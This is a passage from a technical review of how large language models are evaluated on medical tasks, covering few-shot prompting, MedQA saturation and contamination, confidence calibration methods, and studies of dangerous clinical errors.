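Reasoning helped three of these models, one of them greatly, and made no real difference to the fourth. The leaderboard also lists DeepSeek-V3 at 80.9% and DeepSeek-R1 at 90.8%. DeepSeek built both from the same pre-trained model, so the 9.9-point gap comes from later training and the longer reasoning it produced.

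### Examples and the models of 2025 and 2026

Examples can also hurt the performance of models other than o1-preview. DeepSeek's developers, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. They advise users to describe the problem and the answer format without giving examples.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, examined the problem in five open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each question from a mathematics competition and a set of hard science questions, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put their worked solutions in the prompt. Every model did worse with these examples than with none, although the examples should have been close to ideal. On the mathematics questions, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and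 three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on the science questions were smaller.

Worked examples can mislead a model in at least two ways. The model may treat a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copy steps that don't apply. In one case, both problems involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model used a method for making two numbers nearly equal when it should have tested for divisibility by 22. The model may also fail to identify which part of the method carries over. Both failures would be worrying in a prompt full of similar patients, where a model might copy a diagnosis from a case that only superficially resembles the new one.

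Wang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. The model first compares the example with the new problem and writes down what is useful, then solves the new problem without seeing the example. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the mathematics questions from 34% to 48%, and raised the score of o1-mini, a reasoning model, by 2.7 points. Examples can therefore still help with reasoning, though simply pasting them into the prompt may not.

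Evidence from medical questions is milder. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that demonstrations improved accuracy on MedQA only marginally and hardly changed how often models declined to answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helps less than it once did. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that it had limited benefits in modern models, and *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) cites earlier work in which it sometimes lowered accuracy. The evidence suggests that demonstrations no longer raise examination scores much and may lower them. The clearest evidence of harm comes from o1-preview and from open models of 2025, so it may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

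Moor and colleagues, arguing from GPT-3, were right to expect broad ability. o1-preview did well on medical examination questions from the United States, India and Japan without any examples in the prompt. But GPT-3 was a precedent for learning a task from examples in the prompt, which is no longer the main source of a model's breadth. Moor and colleagues' most ambitious cases, a new virus and a new scanner, depend on learning from examples, so higher MedQA scores add little support for them.

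### What examples still convey

A defender of few-shot prompting could reply that examples still help with hospital work, even if examination questions don't need them because the form of a right answer is familiar. Hospital work involves many local formats, policies and definitions that a model can't know in advance.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) strongly supports part of this reply. It tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical notes, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Five randomly chosen demonstrations improved the overall scores of 91 models. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 44.2 to 51.4 out of 100, although its developers advise against giving it demonstrations. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model without built-in reasoning, gained more and reached 55.5, the best score in the study. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only 11 models, and only slightly.

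Examples helped substantially with information extraction, where Wu and colleagues think models need them to clarify detailed definitions and criteria. An example can show whether to label all of "chest pain on exertion" as the symptom or only "chest pain". Examples helped less with assigning standard medical codes, where there was too much to convey, and scores stayed around 15% even with them.

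A result from outside medicine fits this account. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five grades rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The boundary between four-star and five-star reviews is a convention, so the model cannot work it out by reasoning.

The reply is therefore sound for formats and definitions, but it is less clear that examples are the best way to convey them. Wu and colleagues did not try to optimise their instructions, so well-written labelling rules might have achieved some of the same gain. The evidence for local policies is also indirect, because most of these tasks involve classifying or extracting text, and few resemble applying a hospital's own rules for treatment.

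*BRIDGE* also shows that an examination score is a poor guide to how well a model handles clinical text. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 92 on US licensing questions, more than twice its score on clinical text when given no examples. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the *BRIDGE* score averages several measures, some of them strict about exact wording, but a hospital still could not have predicted the *BRIDGE* score from the examination score.

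### What the questions measure

In a 2023 study, Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 on official practice material for the US licensing examination as well as MedQA. About one question in seven referred to a photograph, chart or other image, which the text-only version of GPT-4 could not process. It still answered 68 to 80% of these questions correctly, depending on the material and the prompt, compared with 86 to 90% of the others.

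One question describes a man who has had heartburn after late or spicy meals for ten years, and refers to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the right mechanism from the history alone, since the symptoms pointed to acid reflux. This is sensible reasoning that a good student might also use, but it means that a correct answer to an image question is weak evidence that a model can read the image. Examination questions also differ from clinical practice because their writers select the relevant facts and guarantee that one option is correct.

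Answer options seem to help models less than one might expect. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* compared multiple-choice questions with open ones, and in 7 of 15 cases accuracy was more than 3 points higher without the options. How much a question relies on recall or reasoning may matter more. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) separated questions that mainly test knowledge from those that require reasoning, and models were consistently less accurate on the reasoning questions. Most biomedical models also did much worse when they had to recover from a flawed first step.

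Contamination is a more basic worry, since MedQA has been public for years. The GPT-4 team checked whether the model could reproduce test questions almost word for word. It did so for 17% of the samples from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test, but for none from the official licensing material, which is behind a paywall. This check can detect contamination but not rule it out, because a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

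An examination held after a model's knowledge cutoff is better evidence, because the model can't have memorised the questions. Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview 275 questions from Japan's national medical licensing examination of February 2024, which took place after the model's cutoff. They used the original Japanese and left out questions with images or several right answers. The model scored 98.2%, with five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored 92.7%. Human candidates need about 80% to pass. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't explain o1-preview's high scores, though it may have benefited from similar questions in earlier years' examinations.

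The team did not apply the real Japanese examination's rule that a candidate who chooses four or more "forbidden" options fails, whatever the total score.

Progress was less consistent on other official material. On the practice test for the last step of the US examination, o1-preview scored 80.7%, slightly below the original GPT-4's 81.3%.

### A test that no longer separates models

By April 2026, the top ten models on the Vals AI leaderboard scored between 95.9% and 96.5%. OpenAI's o1, the 2024 successor to o1-preview, was still first, just ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vals AI has archived the test and does not run it on new models.

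Part of the reason is that some MedQA questions are faulty. A Google team found that a small but notable share had wrong answer keys, missing information or ambiguous wording. A model that scores 96% misses about 50 questions, and if many of those are faulty, a higher score would not mean the model is better at medicine. Nori and colleagues suspected that o1-preview had already reached the point where higher scores stop reflecting medical ability.

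Differences in test procedure now affect scores more than differences between the leading models do. Vals AI used its own prompts and selection of questions. It scored o1-preview at 93.0%, three points lower than the Microsoft team did, and the same version of GPT-4o at 88.2%, nearly four points higher. As a result, o1-preview led GPT-4o by 12 points in the Microsoft team's test but by only 5 in Vals AI's.

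Models with equal scores can also differ in ways that matter. Vals AI added racial stereotypes to the questions without changing the right answers. The top-ranked model, o1, was one of only two models whose accuracy dropped significantly for all five racial groups in the test.

Longer, open-ended tasks still distinguish between models. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, which scores written answers to health queries against criteria set by physicians. They compared three general models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI:

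| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 75.2 |

The difference between GPT-5 and Gemini could easily be due to chance on MedQA, but not on HealthBench. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that in that version, Gemini led on licensing questions with 97.4%, while GPT led on realistic conversations with 88.0% to Gemini's 79.3%.

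These results support Moor and colleagues' expectation that general models would overtake specialised ones, at least for answering questions. The HealthBench scores warrant some caution because OpenAI created the benchmark, the model that graded the answers, and the highest-scoring model.

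## Whether a model's confidence matches its chance of being right

A model with a high score on MedQA still gets some questions wrong, and a clinician can't tell from the score which ones. If the model also gave its confidence in each answer, the clinician could check the doubtful answers and spend less time on the rest. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

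### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For every confidence level *p*:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Test sets rarely contain enough answers at any exact level to check this. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

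ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and N is the total. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 65% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. All of the error comes from the answers that a doctor would be most inclined to trust, but a reader can't tell this from the ECE alone, or whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

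A low ECE also does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model in this example got 74 of the 100 questions right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 74%, its ECE would have been zero, but the confidence would not have helped a doctor decide which answers to check. That requires right answers to get more confidence than wrong ones, which AUC can measure when calculated over answers instead of patients. AUC is then the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.59, not much better than the 0.5 it would get by giving every answer the same confidence.

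### A patient's risk and the frequency of the disease

A model's confidence in its answer is different from a patient's risk. If 2% of the patients on a ward will die and a model predicts survival for every patient with 98% confidence, it is right 98% of the time and so perfectly calibrated, but it has not identified any patient at higher risk. A model can also be very confident that a patient has a 30% risk of a stroke, even though whether the stroke will happen is still uncertain.

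A patient's risk depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the findings. Take a test that detects 90% of patients with a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| Share with the disease | True positives | False positives | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
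| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The last column is called the positive predictive value. The test is equally good in both rows, but where the disease is rare, most positive results come from healthy people.

This is a problem for few-shot prompts because people often choose equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Balanced examples show the contrast between the two groups well, but they also imply that half of all patients have the disease. The experiments on majority-label bias showed that the frequency of labels in a prompt affects a model's predictions, so balanced examples could make its probabilities far too high for a rare disease.

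A hospital that knows the true frequency of a disease can adjust for it. A positive result from the test above multiplies the odds of disease by nine, which is 90% divided by 10%. Even odds become 9 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11, or about 8%. The hospital could rescale a model's probabilities in the same way if the disease looks the same in its patients as in the examples.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

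For a multiple-choice question, a program can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it gives to the tokens A, B, C and D. The model has to answer only once, and the method takes almost no extra computing, but some companies withhold these probabilities. *Knowing When to Abstain* excluded OpenAI's reasoning models from some of its tests for this reason. Token probabilities are also harder to interpret for longer answers, since a correct sentence may have a low probability simply because there are many other ways to phrase it.

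A second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is generated text and may be only weakly related to the probabilities the model used to generate its answer.

The third method asks the same question many times and measures how well the answers agree. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models*, applied it to hospital records from Stanford, with questions such as whether a patient would need intensive care on the day of admission. They translated the coded records into plain language, collected repeated answers from GPT models and calculated the entropy of the answers:

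entropy = −Σ p log p

Here *p* is the share of responses that give a particular answer. The entropy is zero if all the responses agree, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 if they divide evenly between "yes" and "no". This method doesn't need access to the model's internal values, but it takes more computation than asking once, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Many methods of estimating a model's confidence can't be used in practice without access to its internal values, such as token probabilities. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods in medical consultations, and 16 of them needed this access.

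Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared the first two methods on 2,522 questions from MedQA. The nine models nearly always stated a confidence above 80%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not they were right. GPT-3.5 typically stated 100%. Token probabilities were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones:

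| Model | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

For GPT-4o, the team found the token probability threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Answers above the threshold were right 98% of the time, and answers below it were right 66% of the time. The published rates imply that a doctor who checked the 28% of answers below the threshold would have caught 87% of the model's mistakes. These figures are probably a little optimistic because the team chose the threshold using the same questions.

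Token probabilities were better mainly at ranking. GPT-4o's average squared error, the Brier score, was almost the same with either method (0.09 and 0.10), and for some larger models stated confidence had the lower calibration error. Researchers also disagree about which method is best in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that favour each of the three methods and shows that the best one can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are identical. A hospital would therefore need to compare the methods on its own task.

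### GPT-4 before and after its later training

Early results on medical questions were encouraging. Nori and colleagues used token probabilities to compare the calibration of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on official practice questions for the US licensing examination. Among answers to which the models assigned an average probability of 96%, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 55% of the time. The team suggested that calibration may improve with scale, but a comparison of two models that also differ in their training is weak evidence of that.

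OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU after pre-training, but that further training before release made its calibration significantly worse. This is compatible with the released GPT-4 being much better calibrated than GPT-3.5.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on the answers that earn the most reward. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a simple adjustment largely corrected the miscalibration in one model trained this way. The adjustment divides the model's scores for the possible answers by a number called the temperature, in this case 2.5, before converting them into probabilities. With two options, this lowers a probability of 99% to 86%.

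However, reinforcement learning may not be the main cause. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning significantly harmed calibration and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did little further harm.

The way developers score models may also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits ignorance. If a wrong answer lost four points and a right one earned one, answering would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 80%.

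### How demonstrations affect calibration

Demonstrations can make a model more accurate and less calibrated at the same time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, gave Meta's LLaMA models up to eight demonstrations. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter model on film reviews:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.083 |
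| 1 | 93% | 0.163 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.112 |
| 8 | 96% | 0.080 |

The model must have been mostly underconfident after one demonstration, because overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, which was only 7%.

The error did not always come back down. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering a set of common-sense questions, the ECE rose from 0.048 without demonstrations to 0.289 with eight. Zhang and colleagues also found that versions of LLaMA fine-tuned for instructions or conversation were more accurate than the originals but less calibrated.

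*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's Flan-T5 on seven classification tasks and found that demonstrations clearly lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on only two. Asking each question several times with different demonstrations or wording, then combining the predictions, improved calibration by 43% on average. The exact figures need caution because, on two tasks, the paper reports an ECE above 0.8 alongside accuracy of about 90%, which overconfidence cannot produce.

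Neither study used medical tasks or a recent model, but they show that a developer can't assume a prompt that improves accuracy also improves calibration.

### Questions about medical images

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice text questions. Models that answer questions about images have been much less well calibrated. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models from three families on questions about scans, such as which organ an image shows or whether it contains an abnormality. They asked each model every question 20 times and used the agreement among its answers as its confidence.

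Every model was overconfident, by between 19 and 34 percentage points. The problem was worse for open questions than for those with fixed options. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their calibration did not reliably improve:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 56% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 61% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 65% | 95% |

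The largest Qwen model gave very consistent answers but was wrong about a third of the time, so agreement among its answers was a poor sign that they were right. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven. Changes to the prompt, including requests for step-by-step reasoning, didn't consistently improve calibration either. Overall, agreement was still better calibrated than the confidence the models stated.

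These results suggest that scale alone will not fix overconfidence about images. However, the largest model in the study had 38 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

### GPT-5 on ordinary questions

Results are better for a stronger model on text. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance examinations, and asked them to state their confidence. They called an error unsafe if the model's stated confidence was above 80%.

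| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Unsafe errors, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-3 (8 billion parameters) | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% |

GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with an expected calibration error of only 0.04. It was only 4 points more accurate than GPT-4o but made about a fifth as many unsafe errors. This is good evidence that stated confidence can be more informative than it was in the models Bentegeac and colleagues tested.

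The team then added warnings to the questions, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 80.9% to 79.8% for GPT-5 and from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o. A well-calibrated model had little reason to become less confident, because the warnings did not change the clinical facts and accuracy stayed about the same. Tahermazandarani and colleagues, however, regard the small drop as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

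### When the right answer is missing

In a second experiment, the team replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". A model could abstain by choosing this option, and any other choice was wrong.

| Model | Abstained | Average confidence | Unsafe errors, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
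| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

(LLaMA-3 abstained on 15.6% of questions, but its published rates do not add up to 100%.)

GPT-5 answered 80.8% of the questions incorrectly, more than GPT-4o did. But it was less confident than on ordinary questions, where it had been the best calibrated model. Only about a quarter of its wrong answers had a confidence above 80%, compared with more than two thirds of GPT-4o's. A hospital that released only answers above that level would have stopped most of GPT-5's errors here, but it would probably also have withheld many correct answers to ordinary questions.

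The experiment removed the correct option but left the description of the patient as complete as before, so it doesn't quite test whether a model detects missing clinical information. An option such as "none of these" would have been accurate. The models may sometimes have been right not to choose "insufficient information", because the information was sufficient.

*Knowing When to Abstain* comes closer to a real consultation. It used GPT-4.1-mini to delete details needed to answer each question, then tested models on the full and shortened questions, both with and without an option to abstain. Offering that option usually increased the models' uncertainty much more than deleting the details did. Part of that increase may occur simply because the model can spread its probability over one more option. The small effect of deleting details is still worrying, because patients often leave out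 something important. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining.

### Differences between groups of patients

An average calibration error can hide large differences between patients. Shen, Szeto and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, used few-shot prompts with images to look for such differences. They gave GPT-4o-mini four labelled examples and asked whether a new image showed glaucoma, a malignant skin lesion or fluid around the lungs. The prompt also included the patient's sex or age.

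| Images | Accuracy | ECE | Gap in calibration error between sexes | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes (glaucoma) | 78% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Skin lesions | 75% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chest X-rays | 66% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The gaps between men and women were small, but those between patients under 60 and older patients were very large. For skin lesions, the gap between age groups was bigger than the average error. A clinician who learned to trust the model on one age group could be badly misled on the other.

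The team corrected the confidence figures with an extension of the label-bias correction, which needs no further labelled images. As the blank case, they gave the model no image and asked about an arbitrary patient, then about an arbitrary patient from each group. If a group's adjustment was very different from the overall one, they moved it closer to the overall one to avoid unstable results. The age gap for skin lesions fell from 0.30 to 0.03, and the overall ECE from 0.24 to 0.03. The correction worked less well on chest X-rays, where the ECE remained at 0.17.

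Like the original correction, this one can remove a justified tendency toward one answer along with a bias. Glaucoma, for example, is more common in older people, so some difference between the age groups may be correct.

### Recalibration on local data

A hospital with labelled cases can correct a model's confidence directly. In Platt scaling, the new confidence is:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × old confidence + b))

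A program chooses the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the new figures to the labelled cases. Byun and colleagues found that this lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.42 to 0.04 on open questions about medical images, and from 0.24 to 0.04 on questions with fixed options. No prompt lowered it nearly as much. They recommend some form of recalibration as the minimum for medical use.

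Platt scaling cannot improve the ranking, though. In the example of 100 answers at the start of this section, recalibration would change 95% confidence to 80% and leave 65% unchanged. The ECE would fall from 0.09 to zero, but the AUC would still be 0.59, because the answers would stay in the same order.

Better ranking requires new information. Byun and colleagues obtained some by slightly altering each image and comparing the model's answers to the original and altered versions, which helps detect answers that are not based on what the image shows. Combining this signal with the model's confidence raised the AUC by 5.3 points on average, but required 20 extra answers per question. As few as 10 to 25 labelled examples gave most of the benefit, and results levelled off between 100 and 200.

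Needing even this modest amount of data weakens the argument for few-shot prompting on tasks with hardly any labelled cases. A hospital might need only ten examples for the prompt but a hundred more to make the confidence figures reliable, plus others to check that the correction worked. It may also have to repeat the work when the prompt changes. Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature did not correct their few-shot models satisfactorily, even when they fitted a separate temperature to each prompt. A more flexible method, which also averages the corrected figures within bins, brought the ECE below 0.1.

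### Conformal prediction

Instead of correcting a probability, conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. A simple version works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled cases that resemble the future ones.
2. For each case, subtract the model's probability for the correct answer from one. A high score means that the model gave the correct answer little probability.
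3. Find the threshold that about 90% of the scores do not exceed.
4. For each new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If a model gives pneumonia 60%, a blood clot in the lung 25% and bronchitis 15%, the set contains pneumonia and the clot. A doctor would then know to investigate both. A set with only one diagnosis would indicate little uncertainty, and the hospital could treat a set with many as a reason to abstain.

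*Knowing When to Abstain* used 30% of its questions to set the threshold and the rest for testing. Larger sets were associated with lower accuracy and more abstention, so a large set was a useful warning. The method can work even with a badly calibrated model, but a poor model will produce large sets, and a set that lists every possible diagnosis is useless even though it always contains the right one.

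The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so the rate could be 95% for one group of patients and 70% for another. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, so it may fail if a hospital starts to see different patients (distribution shift).

Researchers have tried to relax this assumption. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new prompts. On MMLU, its coverage was closer to the intended level than the standard method's. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses changes in the mix of groups. On artificial data, its method restored coverage that the standard method had lost. On a language task, its method and the standard one both came close to the target on average, but the standard method's coverage varied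 more. Such methods still need labelled cases relevant to the new patients, which would be scarce early in an outbreak of a new disease.

### Training for better confidence

Developers can also train a model to give more accurate confidence figures or to abstain. This requires access to the model's parameters, so a hospital that uses a commercial model usually has to rely on the company that built it. The training also has to preserve the quality of the answers. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a penalty for answers that move away from those the model gave before this training. It also states that no earlier method had used training to calibrate medical models that combine images and text.

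*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested such training outside medicine, teaching reasoning models to state their confidence more accurately and then averaging the figures they stated across repeated answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions similar to the training data and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar questions. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions, but the trained model was about as badly calibrated on them as the untrained model had been on familiar ones.

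## Whether errors become less dangerous as accuracy rises

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, and so does the expected calibration error, but wrong answers can have very different consequences for patients. Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions about scans:

| | Right | Wrong, little harm likely | Wrong and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Model B | 90 | 2 | 8 |

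Two models could each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but make different kinds of errors. Model A mostly confuses one kind of harmless cyst with another and makes only one dangerous error, while Model B mistakes torn arteries for strained muscles. If a new version of Model B got 94 questions right but still made five dangerous errors, it would be more accurate than Model A but make five times as many dangerous errors.

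The rate of dangerous errors is the product of two numbers:

dangerous errors = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that are dangerous

Higher accuracy lowers the first number by definition, but may leave the second unchanged.

### Thirty-four models on 200 radiology questions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a method they call SaFE-Scale to test 34 models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Before the tests began, a radiologist had labelled every option for risk. A wrong answer was a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly cause harm, delay or serious mismanagement.

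The team measured the model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed. They counted an error as dangerous overconfidence if the model chose a risky option with at least 80% confidence.

Each model answered the questions under six conditions:

- **Question alone.** The prompt contained only the question and its options.
- **Clinician-written evidence.** The radiologist added a short explanation, typically about 32 words long, of why the correct answer was right.
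- **Evidence with a distraction.** The explanation also included a sentence that was irrelevant or partly conflicting, but did not change the correct answer.
- **Single-step retrieval.** A program searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and added what it found.
- **Multi-step retrieval.** An AI system searched the same source in several steps and wrote a report on the evidence.
- **Long context.** The program filled the prompt with as much retrieved text as the model could take.

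The table gives averages over all 34 models. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Condition | Dangerous overconfidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | High-risk errors (%) | Share of wrong answers that were high-risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 8.0 | 73.5 | 12.0 | 45 |
| Clinician-written evidence | 1.6 | 94.1 | 2.6 | 44 |
| Evidence with a distraction | 2.3 | 92.5 | 3.5 | 47 |
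| Single-step retrieval | 5.7 | 76.0 | 9.6 | 40 |
| Multi-step retrieval | 8.0 | 78.1 | 10.3 | 47 |
| Long context | 6.0 | 74.0 | 10.6 | 41 |

On this test, clinician-written evidence made errors much rarer, but the errors that remained were just as likely to be high-risk. About 43% of the wrong options were labeled high-risk, so the models' mistakes were roughly as dangerous as wrong options picked at random.

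In the clearest case of accuracy and safety diverging, multi-step retrieval was more accurate than single-step retrieval but produced more high-risk errors and more dangerous overconfidence. Compared with giving models only the question, it reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 models and increased it in 18. The models' average confidence in their high-risk errors rose from 88% to 93%, close to the 97% for correct answers, so a doctor could hardly have used confidence to tell these errors from correct answers.

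Wind and colleagues also let groups of three models vote on each answer. When given only the question, a group of mid-sized models was 86.5% accurate and made high-risk errors on 4.5% of questions. A group of larger models was 85.5% accurate but made high-risk errors on 7.5%. This resembles the invented example above, but the groups made only nine and fifteen high-risk errors, so the difference could be due to chance. On average, voting did no better than the best single model in each group. Without added evidence, all three models chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions.

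The dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. When given only the question, more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and all 34 were wrong on one question. A hospital could therefore learn more from reading the worst cases than from comparing averages.

### How far the radiology results reach

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on how a hospital deploys a model than on the model itself. The deployment condition explained 43% of the variation in accuracy and 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family (such as Llama or Qwen) explained 9% and 8%.

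These figures overstate the case. In two of the six conditions, the prompt explained the right answer, and average accuracy in the other four ranged only from 73.5% to 78.1%. Model family is also a crude measure of model choice, because a family includes models of very different sizes. Condition, family and their combination left about 42% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and this includes differences between models of the same family.

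The radiologist wrote the evidence knowing the correct answers, so 94.1% is an upper limit that no real search system should be expected to reach. The questions were text only, although radiologists work mainly with images. The confidence measure shows how stable an answer is, not how likely it is to be right. The labels are also uncertain, since a second radiologist agreed with only 59.8% of the high-risk ones.

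All 34 models were publicly released ones that the team could run locally, so the study doesn't cover the strongest proprietary models. Those models might make fewer high-risk errors, but the study can't show whether the errors they did make would be less severe.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured what models leave out of their advice, which multiple-choice questions can't reveal. It used 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends an inappropriate action, and an error of omission if it leaves out an appropriate one.

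The first version of the study tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. Of the severe errors, 77% were omissions. Recommending nothing would have caused a severe error in about 29% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice by this measure. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten physicians who worked on a subset of the cases without AI.

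Safety was only loosely related to scores on other tests. Its correlation with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 0.61, so the science score accounted for a little over a third of the variation in safety. Safety did not correlate significantly with MedQA scores, perhaps partly because many models' scores were close together near the top.

Models that avoided doubtful recommendations also tended to omit necessary ones, and safety was highest at a moderate level of caution.

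In the 2026 version, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The lowest rate was about a third of the lowest rate in the earlier version, but the prompts and the set of systems had also changed. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested giving the next dose more slowly, after drugs to prevent a reaction.

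Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models than in stronger ones, so the severe errors of a stronger model are more likely to include harmful recommendations. Doctors used to checking weaker models for omissions may need to check stronger ones differently.

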